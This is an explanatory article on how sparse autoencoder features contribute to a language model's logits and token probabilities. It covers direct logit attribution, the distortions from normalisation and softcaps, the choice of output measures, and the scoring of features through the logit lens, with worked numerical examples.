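# How sparse autoencoder features contribute to a language model's token probabilities, and how to compare those contributions across models

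## What are sparse autoencoder features, and where do token probabilities come from?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or apostrophes, so researchers use them as units for explaining what a model computes. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. A feature contributes to these probabilities to the extent that they would differ without it.

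SAEs came into use because single neurons proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works only when few concepts are present at once, so a sum of a few directions should be enough to describe the activations at any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features to find these sums in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied the method to deeper models, chiefly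 the small open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

### From a token to a probability

Suppose a text ends in "let" followed by an apostrophe, and the model has to predict the next token. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one vector per token position. It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which here is the apostrophe.

That vector starts as the apostrophe's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in its embedding matrix. The list has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier positions, which is how the apostrophe's vector can come to carry the fact that "let" stood before it. The MLP works on one position at a time. Both kinds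 of layer add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and point out that it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far:

r = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here e is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in block k.

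After the last block the model normalises r: it divides the vector by a measure of its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight (some designs also subtract the mean first). The unembedding matrix U then turns the result into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit z(v). A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

z = U · norm(r)

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary

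If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit by 1 raises that token's probability to about 0.84 and lowers the other two, even though their logits stay the same. Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

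Because r is a sum and U is a matrix, each logit is almost a sum too, with one term per layer. A teaching page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, presents the prediction as a sum of component outputs. The final normalisation prevents the logit from being an exact sum. Its learned weights can be multiplied into U beforehand, but it also divides by a number that depends on all of r, so changing one term slightly rescales all the others.

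### Tied and untied embeddings

A model has tied embeddings if it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, and untied embeddings if it learns a separate matrix for each. With tied embeddings, a token's logit is the dot product of the final normalised vector and that token's input embedding. If the input token is an apostrophe, any part of its embedding that remains at the end of the residual stream therefore tends to raise the logit for another apostrophe.

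Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer without any layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can at best approximate how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so they argue that we shouldn't expect the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding. Tying the two makes this approximation harder. If we ignore normalisation, a tied model without layers must give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", because a dot product is the same in both orders. The layers have to supply the asymmetry. As a result, an early-layer feature that only represents the current token can have a high output score for that token, even where the model rarely repeats it.

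### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in the model at one token position and computes

f = σ(W x + c)

x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b + ε

The matrix W and the vector c are the encoder. Each row of W is the encoder vector of one feature, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The output for feature i is its activation fᵢ, a non-negative number that gives the feature's strength at this token. The decoder direction dᵢ is the vector the feature adds, b is a bias that is the same for every token, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x the SAE misses. Some papers, including *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), call the learned units latents and keep "feature" for the concepts the model itself may represent.

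A feature's encoder vector and decoder direction don't have to point the same way. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to match, which they call "tied weights" (unrelated to tied embeddings). Lieberum and colleagues started them equal and let them diverge during training.

A dictionary's width is the number of features it contains, and L0 is the number of features with a non-zero activation, which papers usually report as an average over tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, offers widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, with widths of 32,000 to 128,000 and an L0 of 50 or 100. Less than one per cent of a dictionary is therefore active at a typical token.

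The size of an activation means little by itself, because doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) discusses how this rescaling can lower some sparsity penalties without making the activations sparser. The usual remedy is to keep every decoder direction at length one, which *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, does after each training batch. Under any scaling convention, feature i contributes fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction.

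How much the error ε matters depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction recovered 98.2 per cent of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this second measure because zeroing the residual stream harms performance so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. These figures are for one SAE, but for any SAE, the feature contributions add up to the model's output only if the error is included as a separate term.

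### How the activation function enforces sparsity

All SAEs train to make the squared length of ε small. They differ in how they keep the number of active features down.

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the training loss adds a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty), which drives many more of them to zero. The same penalty shrinks the activations that survive, so the SAE tends to understate their size.
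- TopK keeps the k largest values at each token and discards the rest. This fixes L0 in advance and makes the penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that k is only an average and a token can use more or fewer features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection, because a feature's activation should not depend on which other texts happen to share its batch.
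- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, passing values above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. Its loss penalises the number of active features directly, with an approximate gradient for the thresholds because the exact one is zero almost everywhere.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that their method activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, while McDougall and colleagues chose JumpReLU. This choice affects what an activation means, because under TopK a feature can become inactive when others at the same token grow stronger, whereas under ReLU or JumpReLU its activation depends only on its own encoder value and threshold.

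### Where researchers attach SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each block of Gemma 2, and McDougall and colleagues used the same three for Gemma 3. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used a fourth, the neurons inside the MLP. Where an SAE is trained determines what has to happen before its decoder directions reach the residual stream.

| Place | What the SAE reconstructs | How a decoder direction reaches the residual stream |
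|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The running sum after the MLP has added its output | It is already there |
| MLP output | What the MLP adds to the sum | By simple addition |
| Attention output | The joined outputs of the attention heads | Through the layer's output matrix and, in Gemma, a normalisation |
| MLP neurons | The hidden units of the MLP | Through the MLP's output matrix |

SAE reconstruction errors harm a model's predictions more in some places than in others. In Gemma 2, the SAEs left roughly the same fraction of the variance unexplained everywhere, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing an attention or MLP output did. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because all information from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream, while any single layer adds only a small part of that information.

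A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than the activations at one point in the model.

### What a feature responds to, what it writes, and what follows

A feature's encoder and the text that activates it help explain what makes the feature active. The vector the feature writes depends only on its decoder direction and activation. The effect of that vector on the model's output also depends on the rest of the model.

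Cunningham and colleagues studied a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the logit that fell most was for "s", the token that completes "let's" and most possessives. Two other features in the dictionary also responded to apostrophes, but in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". A label based only on the active token would be "apostrophe" for all three.

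Another reason early work examined output effects alongside top-activating text is that an SAE trains on activations and never receives the model's predictions, so it could in principle learn patterns in the training text that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues therefore treated a feature's effect on the output as an independent check. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which their Arabic-script feature was active, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Cunningham and colleagues add that features in late layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations into input-based and output-based ones, and cites two studies from 2025 in which output-based explanations were more promising for controlling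 what a model writes.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

A feature can change the logits by two routes.

```
A feature's activation changes
  -> the residual stream changes at that layer and position
       |
       |-- DIRECT: the change stays in the stream as it is
       |           -> final normalisation -> unembedding -> logits
       |
       |-- INDIRECT: later attention and MLP layers read the change
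                     -> their own outputs change
                     -> final normalisation -> unembedding -> logits

TOTAL: the change in the output with both routes open
```

A feature's direct effect is the change in the logits when the outputs of all later layers stay fixed. Calculating it for every token is called direct logit attribution. The total effect is the change when the later layers run again on the altered residual stream, and the indirect effect is the part of that change due to their response. The direct and indirect effects on the logits add up to the total if the divisor of the final normalisation stays fixed, but the effects on probabilities generally don't add up this way because the softmax is not linear. A feature at one position can affect predictions at later positions only through attention, so all of its influence there is indirect.

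The direct and total effects can differ greatly. If a feature directly adds 2 to the logit of "s" and a later MLP responds to the feature's direction by subtracting 1.5 from that logit, the total effect is 0.5. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this behaviour in some neurons and attention heads, which appear to clear information from the residual stream by writing its negative.

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, no layer comes after the MLP, so a feature's direct effect is its total effect. Apart from the normalisation, this effect grows in proportion to the feature's activation. For larger models, they gave only heuristic arguments that stronger activations have stronger effects, and said they had no conclusive argument.

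## How does an active feature directly change logits and probabilities?

An active feature adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution uses this vector and the model's last two steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding, to calculate the feature's direct effect on each token's logit. The feature's effect on a token's probability also depends on how it changes the other tokens' logits and on the probabilities the model would assign without it.

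### From a decoder direction to a logit

If an SAE reconstructs the residual stream x after some block, at the position from which the model predicts the next token, then fᵢdᵢ is one of the terms in x. Later layers only add to the stream, so fᵢdᵢ is also a term in r, the stream after the last block.

Many current models apply RMS normalisation (RMSNorm) to r before the unembedding:

rms(r) = √(mean of the squared entries of r)

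norm(r) = g ⊙ r / rms(r)

The vector g contains one learned gain per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Models also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If u(t) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, the token's logit is

z(t) = u(t) · (g ⊙ r) / rms(r)

Only the divisor ties the terms of r together, so direct logit attribution computes it with every term present and then treats it as a fixed number, which researchers call freezing the scale. Feature i then contributes

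c(i, t) = fᵢ × u(t) · (g ⊙ dᵢ) / rms(r)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the projections u(t) · (g ⊙ dᵢ) are 2, 0 and −2. If the feature's activation is 2 and rms(r) is 4, the feature contributes 2 × 2 / 4 = 1 to A's logit, 0 to B's and −1 to C's.

The projections depend only on the weights and are the same in every text, while the activation and the divisor depend on the context. The divisor must be computed from the whole stream. If fᵢdᵢ is normalised on its own, the activation cancels, because doubling fᵢ also doubles rms(fᵢdᵢ), and the result is the logits of a stream that contains only this feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) normalises features individually, following earlier work that projects single vectors onto the vocabulary, and describes this as an approximation.

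### The terms that add up to a logit

Replacing x with its SAE decomposition splits the whole logit in the same way:

z(t) = Σ c(i, t) + c(bias, t) + c(error, t) + c(later layers, t)

The sum runs over all active features. The other three terms use the same formula, with the SAE's bias b, the reconstruction error ε or the summed outputs of the later layers in place of fᵢdᵢ. In the three-token example, the full account might look like this:

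| Term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| All other features | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| SAE bias | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later layers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

This sum is exact for any RMSNorm model that outputs z(t) unchanged. It stays exact even if the SAE is poor, but more of the logit then falls in the error row. The later-layers row can include those layers' responses to the feature, which are part of the feature's indirect effect. An SAE trained on a single MLP or attention output needs one more row for the rest of the residual stream.

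In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested features in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went shopping, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They replaced one attention layer's output with the sum of its features plus the error term, then set one feature at a time to zero. Including the error term made the starting point identical to the model's own output, so any change came from removing the feature, not from imperfect reconstruction. Setting any one of three features to zero notably reduced the average gap between the logits of the two names.

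A small error in the activations can still cause a large error in a logit difference, because only the part of ε along u(A) − u(B) affects that difference. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a closely related decomposition. It trains SAEs on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations, which splits u(t) into features while leaving r whole. Each logit is again an exact sum of an offset shared by all tokens, the feature contributions and a residual. The offset cancels in any difference between two logits.

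After the words "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", for example, Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the residual −0.06. Over 8,009 logit differences from six models, the features alone put the correct token of the pair ahead 92.6 per cent of the time, with a median relative error of 10 per cent. The residual mattered more when the logit difference was small. In He and colleagues' test on five models, the features always gave the right sign when the top token was compared with the vocabulary average, but only 82 per cent of the time when it was compared with the runner-up.

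He and colleagues also found that contributions were spread over many features. For a typical score, it took between 65 and 107 features, depending on the model, to cover 80 per cent of the summed absolute contributions. These are features of the unembedding, not of activations, so the counts may not carry over to ordinary SAEs. But even with ordinary SAEs, a small residual should be able to change which of two tokens with similar scores ranks higher.

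### What freezing the scale hides

The contributions add up to the logit because the divisor is frozen. RMSNorm divides the stream by its own size, so increasing every term in r by one per cent leaves all the logits unchanged. If the divisor is allowed to change, the effects of small proportional increases in the individual terms therefore sum to zero rather than to the logit. Direct logit attribution measures how much of the current logit comes from each term, not how the logit would change if that term were removed.

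To answer the second question, let S be rms(r) with the feature present and S′ its value after subtracting fᵢdᵢ from r. The logit without the feature is

z′(t) = (S / S′) × (z(t) − c(i, t))

Freezing the scale assumes that S and S′ are equal. Suppose a model favours A over B by 6 logits, and a feature contributes 1 of them. With a frozen scale, removing the feature leaves a difference of 5. But if removing it also lowers the divisor from 4 to 3.9, the remaining difference is 5 × 4/3.9 ≈ 5.13. The feature's true effect is then 0.87 logits, so a 2.5 per cent change in the divisor has reduced the effect by 13 per cent.

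Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive an equivalent formula for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They argue that S usually exceeds S′ because a head that strongly promotes the correct token is likely to write in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shrinks the stream. They tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the two per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. S was greater than S′ on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Across several models, they estimate that the rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because the ratio varied widely between tokens and they had to cap it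 between 0 and 100 per cent.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated each GPT-2 Small attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit in two ways. They first kept the scale frozen, then subtracted the head's output from r and normalised the result again. On 1,000 text sequences, the average discrepancy was 49 per cent of the average true effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the variable divisor. The discrepancy in that version was exactly zero because the divisor no longer depends on r.

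Both studies are about attention heads, not SAE features. A single feature often writes a smaller vector than a whole head, but this alone doesn't make the frozen value more accurate. Halving a small vector roughly halves both its contribution and its effect on the divisor, so the relative error stays about the same. The vector's angle to the rest of the stream matters more, because a small vector changes the stream's size noticeably for its length if it points along the rest of the stream, but hardly at all if it is at right angles to it.

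A feature that writes a large vector at right angles to the stream can make the model less confident without favouring any token. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 with a divisor of 4, and the feature's vector has an rms of 3 and is also at right angles to every direction that the unembedding reads. The vector contributes zero to every logit, but it raises the divisor to √(4² + 3²) = 5. This shrinks the logits to 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the probability of the top token, A, falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

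*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that work like this. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. A few neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, write large vectors almost entirely into these directions. Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was frozen. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

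Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Fixing three entropy neurons at their average values increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version with a constant divisor. An SAE feature that writes in these directions could change the model's confidence even though its contributions would be near zero. Recomputing the divisor is an easy way to check for this because it needs only r and the feature's vector, without another run of the model.

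The results for random neurons seem hard to reconcile with the 49 per cent discrepancy for heads. Heads and neurons are different components, but the choice of measure may also explain part of the gap. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of one token, whereas the loss Stolfo and colleagues used depends only on differences between logits. If tokens A, B and C have logits of 52, 51 and 50, a two per cent rescaling raises the logit of A by 1.04 but its lead over B by only 0.02. Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit before measuring.

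### LayerNorm and softcaps

Some models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. It subtracts the mean of r's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by the gains and adds a learned vector β:

norm(r) = g ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / σ(r) + β

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so it can act on each term separately. A feature's contribution becomes

c(i, t) = fᵢ × u(t) · (g ⊙ (dᵢ − mean(dᵢ))) / σ(r)

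Subtracting the mean turns a decoder direction of (3, 1, 1, 1), for example, into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and a direction whose entries are all equal has no direct effect. The vector β adds u(t) · β to the logit, which is the same in every context and does not come from any feature. The terms still add up exactly to the logit. Bricken and colleagues subtract the mean when they calculate which tokens a feature favours, but replace the divisor with an approximate scaling.

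A softcap does break the sum. Some Gemma models pass every logit through a function that keeps it within fixed limits. For the two Gemma 4 models that He and colleagues studied, it is

z_capped = 30 × tanh(z / 30)

This leaves small logits almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so no capped logit can reach 30. A logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 20 becomes 17.5. The contributions still add up to z, but the model computes its probabilities from z_capped. Near a logit of 20, an extra contribution of 0.1 raises the capped logit by only about 0.066.

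The softcap never changes the order of the tokens, but it does change their probabilities and makes them depend on any constant added to every logit. If A and B have logits of 20 and 15 before the cap, A ends up about 37 times as likely as B. Adding 5 to both logits keeps the difference before the cap at 5, but A is then only about 20 times as likely. Without a softcap, the ratio would be about 148 in both cases.

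He and colleagues left the Gemma 4 models out of their main comparison because those models' scores are not linear. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) runs Gemma-2-2B with its softcap but calculates direct contributions before the cap is applied. It uses these contributions to describe the shape of a feature's effect across the vocabulary and does not compare their absolute size across model families. To find a feature's direct effect on the probabilities of a model with a softcap, one has to apply the cap to the complete logits with and without the feature and compare the resulting probabilities.

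### From logits to probabilities

For a model without a softcap, let p₀(t) be the probability of token t without the feature and p₁(t) its probability with the feature, and write c(t) for the feature's contribution. With the scale frozen, the softmax gives

p₁(t) = p₀(t) × exp(c(t)) / Σ p₀(v) × exp(c(v))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The feature multiplies each token's probability by exp(c(t)), and the denominator then scales all of them so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

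log p₁(t) − log p₀(t) = c(t) − log Σ p₀(v) × exp(c(v))

The last term is the same for every token. It is a kind of average of the contributions, weighted towards tokens that are already likely and tokens the feature strongly promotes. A token becomes more probable only if its contribution exceeds this average.

In the three-token example, the logits without the feature are all 1, so each probability is 0.333. The feature contributes 1, 0 and −1 to the logits of A, B and C, which changes them to 2, 1 and 0. The average term is log((e + 1 + 1/e) / 3) = 0.309, so the log probability of A rises by 0.691 and its probability rises from 0.333 to 0.665. The probability of B falls to 0.245 although its logit does not change, and the probability of C falls to 0.090.

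Because only differences between logits matter, contributions of 2, 1 and 0 would give the same probabilities. B's contribution would then be positive, but its probability would still fall from 0.333 to 0.245. A positive contribution alone is therefore not evidence that a feature makes a token more likely. Bricken and colleagues point out that contributions therefore have no absolute zero, and shift them so that the median contribution across the vocabulary is zero.

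A feature's effect on probabilities depends on the starting logits as well as on its contributions to them. If the logits for A, B and C start at 6, 1 and 1, A already has a probability of 0.987. The same feature changes the logits to 7, 1 and 0, which raises A's probability only to 0.997. If A's logit instead starts at −9 while B's and C's are 1, the feature raises A's probability from about 0.00002 to 0.00009. This is a fourfold increase, but the model will almost never output A in either case.

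Bricken and colleagues note that contributions could overstate a feature's role in this second situation, where the feature is active only when other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. The same could happen if the feature's projections are too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, or if the normalisation is poorly approximated. The researchers tested for these problems by removing features and found none in the features they examined closely, though their model had only one layer.

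### How the effect grows with the activation

A feature's contribution to each logit is proportional to its activation. Writing w(t) for the contribution per unit of activation, so that c(t) = f × w(t), the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

p(A) / p(B) = (the ratio without the feature) × exp(f × (w(A) − w(B)))

A feature's effect on the odds between two tokens grows exponentially with its activation. If a feature triples the odds of token A against token B at a given activation, it multiplies them by nine at twice that activation and by 27 at three times.

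Probabilities can't grow exponentially for long, because they can't exceed one. The slope of a token's probability as the activation increases is

dp(t)/df = p(t) × (w(t) − Σ p(v) × w(v))

The sum is the average of w under the model's current probabilities. As the favoured token comes to dominate, this average approaches the token's own w and the slope goes to zero. In the example, w is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and with the divisor frozen at 4 the figures are:

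| Activation | Logits of A, B, C | p(A) | p(A) / p(B) | Slope of p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 2.7 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 3, 1, −1 | 0.867 | 7.4 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 4, 1, −2 | 0.950 | 20.1 | 0.025 |

Doubling the activation from 2 to 4 squares the ratio of A's probability to B's, but A's gain over its starting probability less than doubles, from 0.332 to 0.534. If the logits start at 6, 1 and 1, A's probability initially rises by only about 0.010 per unit of activation.

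Holding the divisor fixed is least realistic at very high activations. As a feature's activation grows, the feature dominates the residual stream and the divisor grows with it. The logits then level off at the values they would have if the stream contained only this feature, so further increases in activation barely change them, even without any response from later layers.

A feature hardly affects a token's odds when it is weakly active, because the factor by which it multiplies them grows exponentially with its activation. A feature that multiplies the odds by 20 at an activation of 5 multiplies them by only 1.35 at an activation of 0.5. Weak activations are also often less specific to the feature's label. Arabic script made up 98 per cent of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature had an activation above 5, but only 25 per cent of those on which it was barely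 active. The feature's effect on the output therefore came mostly from cases that fit its label.

### Which output measure answers which question

The example feature has the same contributions whether the logits start at (1, 1, 1) or (6, 1, 1), but its importance differs by a factor of more than 30 on some measures. The last two columns of the table give the change that the feature causes from each starting point:

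| Measure | Question it answers | (1, 1, 1) | (6, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | How much does the feature add to A's score? | 1 | 1 |
| Logit difference, A minus B | How far does it shift the odds between two chosen tokens? | 1 | 1 |
| Log probability of A | By what factor (as a logarithm) does it make A more likely? | 0.691 | 0.010 |
| Probability of A | How much more often would the model output A when sampling? | 0.332 | 0.010 |
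| KL divergence | How much does it change the whole distribution? | 0.266 | 0.006 |

The logit is the only single-token measure that splits exactly into one term per feature. However, it includes changes common to all tokens, which don't affect the output probabilities of a model without a softcap. Centring the logits, as Rushing and Nanda do, removes these common changes and keeps the split exact.

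Contributions to a logit difference also add up exactly and need no centring. The logit difference suits tasks with one right and one wrong answer, such as the choice between "Mary" and "John" that Kissane and colleagues studied. But it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. A feature that adds 3 to the logits of both names leaves their difference unchanged, even though it may make the model much more likely to write one or the other.

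The log probability of the correct token is the natural measure of whether a feature helps the model predict text, because language models are trained to reduce its negative. It takes every competing token into account. But it also gives weight to changes that make no practical difference. For example, the token that went from 0.00002 to 0.00009 gained 1.38 in log probability, twice as much as A gained from the even start.

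Probability is the measure closest to what a user would notice, but features' separate effects on it don't generally add up to their combined effect. Suppose two features each contribute 1, 0 and −1 to the logits of tokens A, B and C, which are otherwise equal. Together they raise the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.867, a gain of 0.534. Removing either one lowers it to 0.665, a loss of 0.202, so the two separate losses add up to only 0.403. In logits, each feature contributes exactly half of the change.

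KL divergence is useful when there is no particular token to ask about. With the scale frozen, the divergence of the distribution without the feature from the one with it is

KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) = Σ p₁(v) × c(v) − log Σ p₀(v) × exp(c(v))

KL divergence is the average change in log probability over the tokens that the complete model would output. When a feature's contributions to the logits are small, it is close to half their variance under the model's probabilities, so a feature that adds the same amount to every likely token has a KL divergence near zero. KL divergence is never negative and doesn't show which tokens became more likely. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the even case gives 0.309 instead of 0.266.

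## What do a feature's weights reveal about the tokens it promotes?

Dropping the activation and the divisor from the formula for a feature's direct contribution leaves one score per vocabulary token:

s(i, t) = u(t) · (g ⊙ dᵢ)

This calculation is the logit lens applied to a decoder direction. The original logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, passes the whole residual stream from an intermediate layer through the unembedding to see which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Scoring a feature requires no input text, and one matrix multiplication compares every decoder direction in an SAE with every token in the vocabulary.

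For an active feature, the activation and the divisor are positive and the same for all tokens, so leaving them out doesn't change how the tokens rank. A feature therefore has the same top ten tokens in every context, though the size of its effect varies.

### The distribution of scores

In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) studied features from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They examined each feature's scores across the whole vocabulary, not just the top ten tokens. The scores typically formed a rough bell curve with some outliers. The high outliers often shared a recognisable theme, such as statistics for one feature. The lowest-scoring tokens often had no common theme.

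They sorted features by three statistics. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Skewness is the average cube of a score's difference from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and is positive when the scores have a long upper tail. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the cube, which makes it very sensitive to outliers. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

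Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, except that one token in a thousand scores 10. The standard deviation rises only to 1.05, but skewness rises to 0.84 and kurtosis to 10.7. If half the tokens instead cluster around 2 and the other half around −2, skewness is 0 and kurtosis falls to 1.7.

| Kind of feature | Shape of the distribution | Typical effect on tokens |
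|---|---|---|
| Local context | Low standard deviation, very high kurtosis | Promotes a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, moderate standard deviation | Promotes a class, such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Suppresses a class of tokens |
| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, often two peaks | Separates tokens by whether they start with a space or a capital letter |

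Bloom and Lin gave no exact thresholds and did not count the features of each kind. They also doubted that a clear boundary separates suppression features from partition features.

A feature's top ten tokens can make it look narrower than it is. A test borrowed from genetics checks whether a chosen set of tokens ranks higher than the rest. The test goes down the feature's ranked list of tokens, raising a running total at each token in the set and lowering it at every other token. One feature's top tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the test suggested that the feature promotes tokens in capitals generally.

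The answer depends on which sets of tokens a researcher tests. Another feature scored highly for boys' names but not for girls' names. "Promotes boys' names" would have been a poor label for it, because it also promoted titles such as "Mr", its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly female terms, and it was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

### How many features have a coherent token list?

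*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, by Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng, applies weight-based scoring to every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two projections. The decoder–unembedding projection is the logit lens, with each decoder direction normalised separately. The encoder–embedding projection takes the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's input embedding to estimate which input tokens activate the feature.

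Liu and Deng call a feature semantic under one of these projections if its scores meet three criteria:

- Levenshtein similarity: the top ten tokens have similar spellings. The similarity of two tokens is 1 minus the number of single-character edits between them divided by the length of the longer one. For "cold" and "colder" it is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.
- Cosine similarity: the embeddings of the top ten tokens point in similar directions.
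- Top-100 entropy: a softmax over the 100 highest scores concentrates on a few tokens. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 4.605 if all 100 are equally likely.

This is a narrow definition. A feature that promotes the names of planets could fail on spelling alone.

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng set each threshold for the decoder–unembedding projection at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same thresholds in every layer. On average across layers, 24.0 per cent of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

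It would be a mistake to conclude that about a quarter of all features are semantic. Half the features at the calibration layer pass each criterion by definition. If the criteria were independent, an eighth of that layer would pass all three, and if they ranked features identically, half would. Choosing another percentile changes the answer greatly:

| Percentile for the thresholds | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
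|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The median is also a different absolute threshold in each model. For example, the top-100 entropy must be below 0.61 in Gemma-2-2B but only below 2.91 in Llama-3.1-8B. The pass rates are therefore better for comparing layers within a model than for comparing models.

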